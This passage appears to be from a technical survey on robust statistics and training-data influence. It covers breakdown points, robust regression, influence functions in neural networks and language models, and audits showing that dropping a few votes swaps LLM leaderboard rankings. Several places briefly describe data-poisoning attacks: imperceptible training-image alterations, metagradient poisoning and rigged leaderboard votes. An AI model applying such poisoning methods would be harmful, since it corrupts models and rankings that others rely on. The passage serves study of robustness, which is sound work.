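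He (2005) replied that the clipped estimator is mathematically legitimate but violates the purpose of the breakdown point, and advised statisticians to remember "the spirit, not the letter" of the definition. Oja and Tyler both considered counting an estimate as broken when it reaches the edge of its possible values, which would make the constant estimator broken from the start. Genton and Lucas (2005) proposed that an estimator breaks down when it no longer carries information about the clean data. Under this definition, one enormous outlier breaks the clipped estimator, because it fixes the estimate at $n$ or $-n$ whatever the other points are.

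In their *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups"* (2005), Davies and Gather objected that a definition based on information leaves out the size of the error. Their example was life insurance in Germany, where the law sets the life expectancies that companies must use. A fixed figure of 75 years for men would contain no information about a company's data but would do little damage, whereas a fixed 65 would be ruinous because it is much further from the truth.

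Davies and Gather also thought that the ceiling on the breakdown point of equivariant estimators was fragile. Its proof needs one half of the data to be an exact shifted copy of the other, such as 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8 and the same three numbers shifted far to the right. If one copied value is off by 0.01, the median still breaks down, but one can easily construct an equivariant estimator that does not. Rousseeuw (2005) answered that breakdown is a worst-case concept, so one dataset that breaks every equivariant estimator is enough to establish the ceiling. Hampel guessed that the constructed estimator would have a breakdown point of only 0.005 under the Prohorov distance, since moving values by 0.005 can make the copy exact again.

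The replies show that the ceiling still holds for estimates of a centre, but they do not give a definition of breakdown that works in every setting. A classifier's predicted probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, so breakdown cannot mean that they go to infinity. For a classification tree, He suggested that breakdown could mean doing no better than a random guess.

### One leverage point in a regression

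Linear regression predicts a number $y$ from inputs $x$ by fitting $p$ coefficients, usually including a constant term. The inputs can be wrong as well as the output, a kind of bad data that a list of weights cannot have.

Suppose eleven rods cut from the same bar have lengths of 1 to 11 centimetres, in steps of 1 centimetre, and weigh exactly 2 grams per centimetre. Least squares, which minimises the sum of squared residuals, finds the slope of 2. A clerk then enters the 6.00-centimetre rod as 600 centimetres, with its correct weight of 12 grams. The fitted slope falls to 0.0007, and the model predicts about 12 grams for every real rod. The bad entry has the smallest residual, about 0.4 grams, while the predictions for the shortest and longest rods are wrong by about 10 grams.

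A leverage point is an example with unusual inputs. Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst (2008), in *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods*, call it good if it follows the same pattern as the majority and bad if it does not. A correctly weighed 600-centimetre rod would be a good leverage point and would help determine the slope. Bad leverage points often go unnoticed because they pull the fitted line towards themselves, which makes their residuals small.

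Bounding the effect of the residual does not solve this problem. In regression, an example with residual $r$ pulls on the coefficients with strength $\psi(r)\,x$, so a long enough rod has a large pull even when $\psi$ is bounded. With the absolute loss, the bad entry gives the true line a total loss of 1,188, while a flat line at 12 grams has a total loss of only 60, so the best fit is again almost flat. An attacker who chooses both the length and the weight of one rod can produce any slope. *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* (2015) accordingly gives a breakdown point of $1/n$ for regression M-estimators with a convex loss.

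Colin Mallows proposed in 1975 to reduce the weight of examples with unusual inputs. The coefficients then solve

$$\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\psi\!\left(\frac{r_i}{\hat\sigma}\right) x_i = 0,$$

where $\hat\sigma$ estimates the spread of the residuals. If $w(x)\,x$ is bounded as well as $\psi$, the influence function is bounded. *Robust Linear Regression* (2014) gives the weight as $\sqrt{1-h}$, where $h$ is a standard measure of leverage between 0 and 1. The 600-centimetre rod has $h = 0.9997$ and a weight of about 0.018. With these weights and the absolute loss, the true line costs 21 and the flat line 57, and the fitted slope is exactly 2 again.

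But suppose the clerk makes the same mistake with the 5-centimetre rod, entering it as 500. Each bad entry now looks less unusual because the other is also far away. Their leverages are 0.59 and 0.41, and their weights rise to 0.64 and 0.77. The method handled one bad entry perfectly, but with two out of eleven the fitted line is almost flat again.

Better measures of leverage give only limited protection. According to *Robust Linear Regression*, the breakdown point of Mallows's method is at most $1/(p+1)$, where $p$ is the number of coefficients. The method can therefore survive at most a third of bad data when fitting a line with a slope and a constant, and less than 5% when fitting a model with 20 coefficients, which is below the 5–10% of gross errors that Hampel considered usual. Hubert and colleagues credit Maronna, Bustos and Yohai (1979) with showing that the breakdown point of such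 methods falls to zero as $p$ grows if $\psi$ never decreases. Redescending versions can avoid this decline.

Bounded influence therefore does not imply a high breakdown point. The influence function describes the effect of a tiny amount of contamination, so the clean data determine which inputs count as unusual. A larger group of bad points can change which inputs do. *Breakdown Properties of the M-Estimators of Multivariate Scatter* (2014) studies estimators of how widely data spread in each direction. Their breakdown point is also at most $1/(p+1)$ for data with $p$ dimensions, and the paper traces this low value mainly to bad points that all lie in one plane.

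### Fitting only most of the data

Peter Rousseeuw published two regression methods in 1984 that can survive almost 50% bad data, whatever the number of coefficients, if the sample is large enough. Least median of squares minimises the median of the squared residuals, an idea that Hampel had described in 1975. Least trimmed squares minimises the sum of the $h$ smallest squared residuals,

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{h} r^2_{(i)}(\theta), \qquad r^2_{(1)} \le r^2_{(2)} \le \dots \le r^2_{(n)},$$

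where $h$ is now a number of examples and not a leverage. For the rods, take $h = 8$. Even with both typing errors, nine rods lie exactly on the true line, so that line has a trimmed sum of zero and the method returns a slope of 2. The wrong lengths have no effect, however large they are.

The breakdown point of least trimmed squares is about $(n-h)/n$, which approaches 50% when $h$ is just over half of $n$. Hubert and colleagues usually set $h$ to 75% of the data. This lowers the breakdown point to 25%, which they consider enough for most applications, and makes the estimate more precise on clean data. Least median of squares converges so slowly that its efficiency is zero in large samples.

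The trimmed loss is harder to minimize because it is not convex, and an exact search would have to consider which $h$ examples to keep. With 100 examples and $h = 75$, there are about $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ choices. Practical algorithms only approximate the answer by repeatedly fitting a subset and then selecting the examples with the smallest residuals.

Hubert and colleagues illustrate the method with 56,744 stars from the Digitized Palomar Sky Survey, predicting one measured characteristic from eight others. The least squares residuals suggested that most stars followed a single trend. Least trimmed squares revealed a large group of bad leverage points, which were giant stars. Their measurements were not mistakes, so analysts still need to check the points that a trimmed fit leaves out.

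### The maximum-bias curve

The breakdown point records only where the worst-case error becomes infinite. The maximum-bias curve gives the worst-case error at every level of contamination:

$$b(\varepsilon) = \sup_G \big|T\big((1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon G\big) - T(F)\big|.$$

For well-behaved estimators, the slope of the maximum-bias curve at $\varepsilon = 0$ is the gross-error sensitivity, the largest influence any single point can have. The breakdown point is the contamination level $\varepsilon$ at which the same curve goes to infinity.

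For the median of standard normal data, the worst contamination lies entirely on one side. With $\Phi(m)$ as the probability that a standard normal value is at most $m$, the equation for the contaminated median in the previous section gives

$$b(\varepsilon) = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\right).$$

The slope at zero is again 1.25, and the curve goes to infinity at $\varepsilon = \tfrac12$. The table compares it with three other estimators of the centre of standard normal data. The shifts are in standard deviations, and Huber's estimator uses $k = 1.345$ and the true spread.

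| Share of bad data | Mean | 20% trimmed mean | Huber | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no limit | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 10% | no limit | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 19% | no limit | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 25% | no limit | no limit | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| 40% | no limit | no limit | 1.25 | 0.97 |
| 49% | no limit | no limit | 2.58 | 2.06 |
| 50% | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The trimmed mean's worst shift is at most 0.42 up to 20% contamination and unbounded beyond that. The median deteriorates gradually and can be badly wrong long before it breaks down. At 40% contamination, about 83% of the clean data can lie below the estimated median, and at 49% about 98% can. Huber's estimator has the same breakdown point as the median but a larger worst-case error at every contamination level below that point.

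Hampel also gave a rule of thumb that, under mild conditions, the tangent line is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. For the median, a quarter of the breakdown point is 12.5% contamination, where the tangent line gives a shift of 0.16 and the true worst case is 0.18. At 25%, half the breakdown point, the tangent line gives 0.31 and the true worst case is 0.43. The rule fails for the two normal clusters in the previous section, where the tangent line was already far off at 1% contamination.

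People often care about a particular size of error. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, use that term for the smallest share of a dataset that someone must change to move an estimate by a chosen amount $\eta$. The usual finite-sample breakdown point is the limit as $\eta$ goes to infinity. Moving the median of the eleven coins by 0.3 grams takes three changed weights, moving it by 0.5 grams takes five, and any larger shift takes six. One changed weight is enough to move the mean by any of these amounts. Ke and Avella Medina extend the idea to statistical tests, where it gives the number of changed observations that would reverse a conclusion.

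Moderately distant outliers can do more damage than extreme ones. *A Parametric Framework for the Comparison of Methods of Very Robust Regression* (2014) simulates a cluster of outliers at different positions around a regression line fitted by least trimmed squares. The bias is appreciable only when the cluster is at an intermediate distance from the line. It is negligible when the cluster is very close, and also when it is far away, because the method then easily discounts it. As with the biweight, an attacker who cannot corrupt enough data to reach the breakdown point would therefore place the poisoned examples at a moderate distance.

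## Influence functions for trained neural networks

In robust statistics, researchers use the influence function to choose between estimators. People who have already trained a neural network more often want to know which training examples led to a particular answer. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used the same derivative to estimate each example's effect without retraining the model.

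### The effect of one example on one prediction

Let $\hat\theta$ minimise the average loss over $n$ training examples, and give one example, $z$, a small extra weight $\varepsilon$. The new parameters are

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta, z_i) + \varepsilon\,\ell(\theta, z).$$

The earlier derivation for M-estimators applies here, with the pull $\psi$ equal to minus the gradient of the loss. If $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss, it gives

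$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\hat\theta, z).$$

By the chain rule, multiplying by the gradient of the loss at a test example gives the effect on that loss:

$$\mathcal I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla\ell(\hat\theta, z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\hat\theta, z).$$

Removing $z$ amounts to setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted change in the test loss is $-\mathcal I/n$.

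We can work this out by hand for a one-parameter model that classifies coins as genuine or counterfeit. Let $x$ be a coin's weight in grams minus 9, and let $\sigma(\theta x)$ be the model's probability that the coin is genuine, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. With labels $y = +1$ for genuine and $-1$ for counterfeit, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-y\theta x})$. Its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $-\sigma(-y\theta x)\,yx$, and its second derivative is $\sigma(\theta x)\,\sigma(-\theta x)\,x^2$.

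Suppose each of ten training coins weighs either 8 or 10 grams, so $x$ is $-1$ or $+1$. Eight are labelled correctly and two incorrectly. Training then gives $\sigma(\hat\theta) = 0.8$, so $\hat\theta = \ln 4 \approx 1.386$ and $H = 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. The gradient is $-0.2$ for each correctly labelled coin and $+0.8$ for each incorrectly labelled one. The test coin is genuine and weighs 10 grams, so its loss is $-\ln 0.8 = 0.223$ and its gradient is $-0.2$.

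For a wrongly labelled coin, $\mathcal I = -(-0.2)(0.8)/0.16 = 1$, so the formula predicts that removing it changes the test loss by $-0.1$. Refitting the model to the other nine coins gives $\sigma(\hat\theta) = 8/9$ and an actual change of $-0.105$. For a correctly labelled coin, the predicted change is $+0.025$ and the actual change is $+0.028$.

Koh and Liang point out that examples with high training loss have more influence, as the wrongly labelled coins do here. Influence also depends on the input. A 19-gram coin labelled "counterfeit" would have a gradient of almost 10 and an influence of 12.5 on the same test loss. The logistic loss limits the effect of a wrong label but not of an unusual input, which is the leverage problem from linear regression.

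With $p$ parameters the Hessian has $p^2$ entries, far too many to store for a large network. Koh and Liang avoid storing it by solving for the vector $H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\hat\theta, z_{\text{test}})$ once, using only products of $H$ with vectors, and multiplying the result by the gradient of each training example. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their predictions closely matched the results of retraining for a logistic model with 7,840 parameters. For a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

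### From all possible points to the ones in the dataset

Hampel's gross-error sensitivity describes a training rule by the largest influence that any possible point could have, including points that nobody has recorded. Koh and Liang instead calculated the influence of actual training examples to explain one model.

In "Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions", Koh and Liang used hospital records of about 20,000 diabetic patients, 24 of whom were children. They deleted the records of 20 children who had not been readmitted, which left four children, three of whom had been. A model trained on the remaining records made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. Koh and Liang also flipped 10% of the labels in a spam dataset.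 Checking the emails with the most influence on their own loss corrected the labels faster than checking those with the highest loss.

These methods help find bad data already in a dataset, but the largest influence in that dataset does not limit what an attacker could achieve with an example of their own design. Koh and Liang showed this with a classifier of dogs and fish, retraining only its last layer. They used the derivative of influence with respect to a training image's pixels to alter the image too slightly for anyone to see. Altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the model's answer on 335 of 591 test images, each attacked separately. Altering ten training images per attack flipped all but one of the 591 answers.

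### What fails in a deep network

The derivation assumes that training ends at a unique minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there. Replacing $\theta$ in the coin model with a product $ab$, which makes it a tiny two-layer network, violates both assumptions. Every pair with $ab = 1.386$ gives the same predictions and the same loss. The loss is flat along this curve of solutions, so the Hessian is singular and $H^{-1}$ does not exist.

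The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small number $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. With $a = b$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the damped formula predicts that removing a wrongly labelled coin changes the test loss by $-0.098$, close to the earlier $-0.100$. Damping works well here because moving along the flat direction leaves every prediction unchanged. In a large network, moving along a direction that is flat on the training data can still change predictions on other inputs, and the predicted change in test loss then depends on $\lambda$.

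Engineers usually stop training before the gradient reaches zero. If they then remove an example and continue training, the extra training can change the model more than the removal does. Retraining from a new random seed also changes the model for reasons unrelated to the missing example.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, measured how much these problems matter. They compared predicted changes in test loss with the actual changes after removing an example and continuing training from the fitted parameters. On the Iris dataset, they used networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that adds curvature, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and greater depth also made the estimates worse.

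On MNIST, for the test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation was 0.87 for a small network with about 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much larger one. Several networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, were exceptions to the pattern and gave better estimates without weight decay. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images, the correlations were below 0.15. Retraining was an unreliable basis for comparison there, because two more passes over the complete data changed the loss on one test image by 0.68.

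### A different question

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the mismatch between influence functions and retraining into five parts. Three arise because retraining differs from the procedure that the formula describes. It starts from random parameters, has no damping, and continues towards a minimum that the original run never reached. The other two are approximation errors, from treating a curve as a straight line and from inverting the Hessian inexactly. For most of the neural networks that Bae and colleagues tested, the approximation errors were at least ten times smaller than the other parts.

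They concluded that the damped formula approximates what they named the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at the end of training, whether or not they are a minimum, and let $f_\theta(x)$ be the model's output. The PBRF is

$$\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(f_\theta(x_i), f_{\theta^s}(x_i)\big) - \varepsilon\,\ell(\theta, z) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2.$$

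The first term penalises changes to the predictions on the training data. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, the gap at the new output between the loss and its tangent taken at the old output. For squared loss, it is half the squared difference between the two outputs. The second term rewards a higher loss on $z$, where $\varepsilon = 1/n$ corresponds to removing $z$, and the third keeps the parameters near their old values. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the minimum is $\theta^s$, so we need not assume that training had finished.

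Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples from MNIST, one at a time, and correlated the influence estimates with three versions of the actual change in test loss.

| Network | Retraining from the start | Retraining from $\theta^s$ | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
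| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions, a correlation smaller than about 0.44 is compatible with no relationship, and most of the retraining correlations are smaller than that. The agreement with the PBRF is far too strong to be chance.

Many researchers accept this interpretation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents the PBRF as a way to define influence without unrealistic assumptions. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies influence functions to grammar, treats a score as the model's response to extra weight on a sentence, not as a prediction of how the model would change if it were retrained without that sentence.

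The PBRF may be enough for finding mislabelled examples, but it is a poor substitute for retraining when measuring robustness. Robustness concerns the model that the training rule would have produced from other data. The PBRF keeps the new model close to the old one, so it cannot show that a different dataset would have led to a very different model.

### Tests on language models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Roger Grosse and colleagues applied the damped formula to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC, which approximates the curvature of each layer with a product of two small matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full Hessian would have $10^{12}$ entries, while the two small matrices together have about two million. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates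 against the PBRF rather than against retrained models.

Later work has tested whether models learned something from the highest-ranked texts. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained one model on a full dataset and another on the same data after removing every sentence with a chosen property that their filters could find. They kept only the test sentences that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For these, a good method should rank the removed sentences highly. The models resembled GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and the largest dataset had 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

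The results depended on the property. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences had the same construction. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the share was at most 30%, while BM25, a standard keyword search, reached 100%. For facts, the share was at most 35%. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Some of these sentences may well have affected the model's answer without stating the fact, so a low share does not prove that the influence estimate is wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues used only one random seed for each dataset size.

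Two earlier studies found similarly weak results for facts. Chang and colleagues (2025) found that keyword search was better than an influence method at retrieving texts that state a fact. Ruis and colleagues (2025), who used models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, found the supporting document among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that keyword search does worse than gradient-based methods on other benchmarks. To address this conflict, it introduces a benchmark of invented facts, which a model can learn only from the documents that state them.

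Other tests compare influence predictions with results from retrained models. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes one such test, in which GPT-2 is retrained 100 times, each time on half of the training text. The influence method adds up the scores of the texts in each half, and the test measures how well these totals predict the ranking of the retrained models' losses. The test uses 100 fixed halves, whereas an attacker would choose the group of examples that does the most harm.

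The strongest positive results come from a method that doesn't use the Hessian. *MAGIC* (2025), by Ilyas and Engstrom, treats a training run with fixed random choices as a single calculation whose inputs include a weight for every example. The method works backwards through the run to compute the derivative of the final prediction with respect to these weights. It doesn't require the model to be at a minimum of the loss, and it needs no damping. Its only approximation is to treat the effect of changing the weights as linear. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that these derivatives predict the effect of removing training data almost perfectly.

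This accuracy takes a lot of compute, because MAGIC needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole training process for each test example. The result also applies to only one training run, so predicting what training does on average requires repeating the calculation for several seeds. *Bergson* (2026) presents a software library that includes the first open-source implementation of MAGIC.

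*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) applies derivatives of this kind to models with up to 2 billion parameters. The derivatives predicted the effects of small changes well only after the training algorithms were modified, so an exact derivative is not always useful. The paper also uses the derivatives to poison training data and lower a model's accuracy, an attack that relies on predicting the result of retraining.

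### Why the effects of groups do not add up

Influence functions predict the effect of removing a group by adding up the influences of its members. In the coin model, the predicted change in $\theta$ is 0.5 for removing either wrongly labelled coin and 1.0 for removing both. If we remove both, the model fits the remaining eight labels perfectly and $\theta$ goes to infinity.

The error is just as serious in linear regression, where each single estimate can look harmless. Suppose the eleven rods of the previous section are measured correctly, but a clerk adds two identical bad entries of 600 centimetres and 12 grams. A line fitted without a constant term then has a slope of 0.021. The influence function predicts that removing one bad entry raises the slope by 0.0007 and removing both raises it by 0.0014. Removing one actually raises it by 0.0014, but removing both raises it by 1.98, to the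 true value of 2.

The prediction fails because it divides by the curvature of all the data, including the curvature that the bad entries supply. When one bad entry goes, the other still holds the line down. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, derived a correction for removing $k$ copies of one example:

$$\text{corrected effect} = \frac{\text{predicted effect}}{1 - kh},$$

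where $h$ is the share of the curvature in that example's direction that one copy supplies. The correction is exact for squared loss and approximate for logistic loss. Each bad rod has $h = 0.4996$, so for both together the denominator is only 0.0007.

The influence function makes the opposite error when we add data. If we start with the eleven correct rods, it predicts that one bad entry lowers the slope by about 1,400, but the actual drop is 1.98. An analyst would see an enormous danger when computing influences on the clean data, but almost none after two such entries had been added. Small influences in a finished dataset are therefore no evidence that the training rule is robust.

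Real groups are usually less extreme. Koh and colleagues fitted logistic models to five datasets and removed 1,700 groups from each, with each group containing 0.25% to 25% of the examples. Many groups were made up of examples with similar features or gradients, chosen so that the approximation would do badly. The predictions mostly underestimated the effect of removing a group but ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. Koh and colleagues could not explain this success theoretically, and they constructed artificial data in which the predicted effect of a group had the wrong sign.

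These experiments used convex models, and Koh and colleagues left open whether the pattern holds for neural networks. Bae and colleagues found that the error of the straight-line approximation rises sharply in a network as more examples are removed, even when measured against the PBRF. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) studies how a sum can hide large effects that cancel. Its method divides a group into clusters and uses the curvature of the removed examples to adjust the weight of each cluster's contribution. This predicts the PBRF better than the plain sum does, but the paper does not test it against full retraining.

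### Auditing a result by dropping data

A sum of influences can be a poor estimate of a group's effect and still identify the right group to remove. Tamara Broderick, Ryan Giordano and Rachael Meager used such sums to check statistical conclusions in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020). They showed that removing less than 1% of the sample could reverse some results of prominent economics studies, even where the standard errors were small.

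The auditor first expresses the conclusion as a number whose sign matters, such as the difference between two groups. As *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) describes in an application to genetics, the auditor then computes each example's influence on that number. Starting with the examples whose removal would push the number furthest toward the opposite sign, the auditor adds up their influences until the predicted total is enough to change the sign. Finally, the auditor refits the model without those examples to check whether the conclusion changes.

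Suppose we ask whether dropping two of the thirteen rod entries could raise the slope above 1. The two bad entries rank first because they are the only ones whose removal raises the slope. From their predicted total of 0.0014, we would expect the answer to be no, but refitting without them gives a slope of 2. This is an actual result, so the worst case must be at least that bad. If the refit had changed the slope little, we would have learned much less, since removing some other pair might have raised the slope more.

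In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) audited leaderboards of language models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site's ranking comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a score $\theta_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ to $\sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j)$. This is a form of logistic regression, so the influence formula avoids most of the problems it has with neural networks. Auditing a dataset of about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a laptop.

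Dropping two of 57,477 votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In each of these votes, one of these two models had lost to a model ranked 43rd or 45th. Under the Bradley–Terry model, such an upset has nearly the most influence a single vote can have. Huang and colleagues ran the same audit on other leaderboards and on basketball results.

| Data | Results dropped to swap the top two | Share |
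|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by a language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench does better because it has expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. They also found that models with closer scores are easier to swap. Two votes were enough on Chatbot Arena because the leaders, two versions of GPT-4, were almost tied, so a tiny change in the scores could swap them. In the terms of Ke and Avella Medina, this is a low threshold for a very small $\eta$, and it does not mean that two votes could make the scores arbitrarily bad.

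Huang and colleagues recomputed the scores after every removal, so each swap they report is certain, but they warn that the audit can miss other swaps. The audit also only removes votes, whereas an attacker can add votes and choose their outcomes. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Min and colleagues (2025) in which a few hundred rigged votes, among about 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of the Chatbot Arena ranking.

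## What counts as breakdown in a neural network

The classical breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can send an estimate to infinity. An infinite estimate of a coin's weight is plainly worthless. But this criterion can mislead for a trained model, because a good classifier can have infinitely large parameters and a useless or dangerous one can have parameters of ordinary size.

### Slopes that shrink to zero

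The coin classifier from the previous section estimates the probability that a coin is genuine as $\sigma(\theta x)$, where $x$ is the coin's weight minus 9 grams. Fitting it to ten coins, two of them mislabelled, gave $\theta = 1.386$. If a clerk adds a counterfeit with a recorded weight of 1,000 grams to the training data, the fitted $\theta$ falls to $-0.006$, and the probability that a 10-gram coin is genuine falls from 80% to 49.9%. A heavier entry would leave $\theta$ even closer to zero.

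No added coin can send $\theta$ to infinity. At $\theta = 0$ every coin has a loss of $\ln 2$, so the total for eleven coins is 7.6. For positive $\theta$, the two wrongly labelled coins alone have a combined loss of more than $2\theta$, so any $\theta$ above 3.8 gives a higher total loss than $\theta = 0$, whatever the eleventh coin weighs. The eight correctly labelled coins rule out large negative values in the same way.

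Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, proved that logistic regression's coefficients stay bounded when any fixed number of outliers is added, provided the two classes overlap in the clean data. But $2(p-1)$ well-placed outliers can bring all the slopes arbitrarily close to zero, where $p$ is the number of coefficients including the constant. With 20 inputs and 1,000 clean examples, that is 40 outliers, or 3.8% of the enlarged dataset, and the share tends to zero as the dataset grows. The most dangerous outliers are leverage points with the wrong label. Croux and colleagues add that this kind of failure is hard to notice because the standard errors don't explode when the coefficients shrink, as they do when the coefficients explode.

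In a test of this result on 39 observations of whether blood vessels in the skin constricted after a person breathed in, a single bad leverage point drove both slopes from about 5 towards zero. The share of correct classifications came close to 50%, the success rate of a random guess.

If the adversary replaces examples instead of adding them, $\theta$ can go to infinity without the model failing. For example, if the adversary replaces the two wrongly labelled coins with correctly labelled ones, the best $\theta$ is infinite because the model can then fit every label perfectly. The classical definition counts this as breakdown, even though the replacements corrected the dataset. Croux and colleagues cite a 1994 result by Andreas Christmann that the number of replacements needed for breakdown depends only on how many observations overlap. This number is the same for every sensible estimator,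 so we cannot use it to compare them. Croux and colleagues therefore allowed only additions, and counted the estimator as broken if its slopes could go either to infinity or to zero.

### One function, many parameter vectors

A deeper objection is that the breakdown point can change when the same model is written with different parameters. For this reason, Stromberg and Ruppert (1989), in *Breakdown in Nonlinear Regression*, considered the usual definition inadequate for nonlinear models.

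For the coin classifier, we could report $s = 1/\theta$, the number of grams that changes the log-odds by one, instead of $\theta$, and the predictions would be identical. The 1,000-gram counterfeit moves $s$ from 0.72 to about $-171$ grams, and a heavier one would move it further, without limit. The same classifier, fitted to the same ten coins, therefore has an addition breakdown point of 1 if we measure breakdown by $\theta$ and 1/11 if we measure it by $s$.

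A neural network can also have large parameters without having broken down. In the two-layer version of the coin model, where $\theta = ab$, multiplying $a$ by a million and dividing $b$ by a million doesn't change any predictions.

Small parameters are no reassurance either. Suppose a network with two output classes trains with the logistic loss and a weight-decay penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$. With all parameters at zero, the network gives every example a probability of one half and a loss of $\ln 2$, whatever the dataset. The best parameters must do at least as well, so

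$$\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \le \ln 2.$$

For $\lambda = 0.0001$, the parameter vector can never be longer than 118, even if an attacker writes the entire training set. The network therefore has a parameter breakdown point of 1, although it learns whatever the attacker chooses.

### Breakdown of predictions

Stromberg and Ruppert defined breakdown in terms of the fitted model's predictions instead of its parameters. The predictions do not depend on how we write the model. This is a clear improvement for regression, but a classifier's predictions are bounded, so we still have to decide which ones count as broken. Croux and colleagues, following Stromberg and Ruppert, say that the fitted values break down when they are all 0 or 1. By that standard, the classifier trained on repaired labels is broken, but the one with $\theta = -0.006$ is not, even though it gives every ordinary coin a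 probability of about one half.

Okuno and Yagishita (2023), in *Outlier-robust neural network training*, credit Sakata and White (1995) with the argument that each family of models needs its own definition of breakdown. One such definition, which He proposed for classification trees, is that a tree has broken down when it does no better than a random guess.

The support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, is a case where someone has worked out the exact answer. Its usual loss is convex and grows without limit for badly misclassified examples, so outliers can dominate it. Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda (2014), in *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine*, studied a variant that discards the worst-fitting share $\mu$ of the training examples. Let $r$ be the share of the smaller class in the clean data, and let $s$ now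 be a setting of the algorithm, the minimum share of examples on which the boundary depends. For the bounded kernels that keep the analysis simple, the breakdown point is exactly $\mu$ if

$$\mu < \frac r2 \quad\text{and}\quad s \le 2(r - 2\mu).$$

The limit on $\mu$ is lower than the usual one half. It must stay below 25% when the two classes are equally common, and below 5% when the smaller class makes up 10% of the data, because an attacker could otherwise replace most of the smaller class. The second condition limits the model's complexity. With equal classes, the boundary can depend on up to 60% of the examples if the machine discards 10% of the data, but only on up to 20% if it discards 20%. Kanamori and colleagues defined breakdown by the size of the fitted function, not by its errors. The two measures agreed in their simulations with 200 examples, where the worst test error was close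 to 50% when the settings violated the second condition.

Lecué and Lerasle (2017), in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*, put the prediction error itself into the definition. Let $f^*$ be the best function in the model family, $\mathcal R$ an error that we are willing to accept, and $1-\delta$ the confidence that we demand. Their breakdown number is the smallest number of added points $k$ for which we can no longer guarantee

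$$\Pr\Big(\sup_{|\mathcal O| = k} \big\|T(\mathcal D \cup \mathcal O) - f^*\big\| \le \mathcal R\Big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is a clean random sample, $\mathcal O$ is the set of bad points, and the norm measures the typical difference between the two functions' predictions. An estimator that ignores the data no longer scores well, because it misses the target even with $k = 0$.

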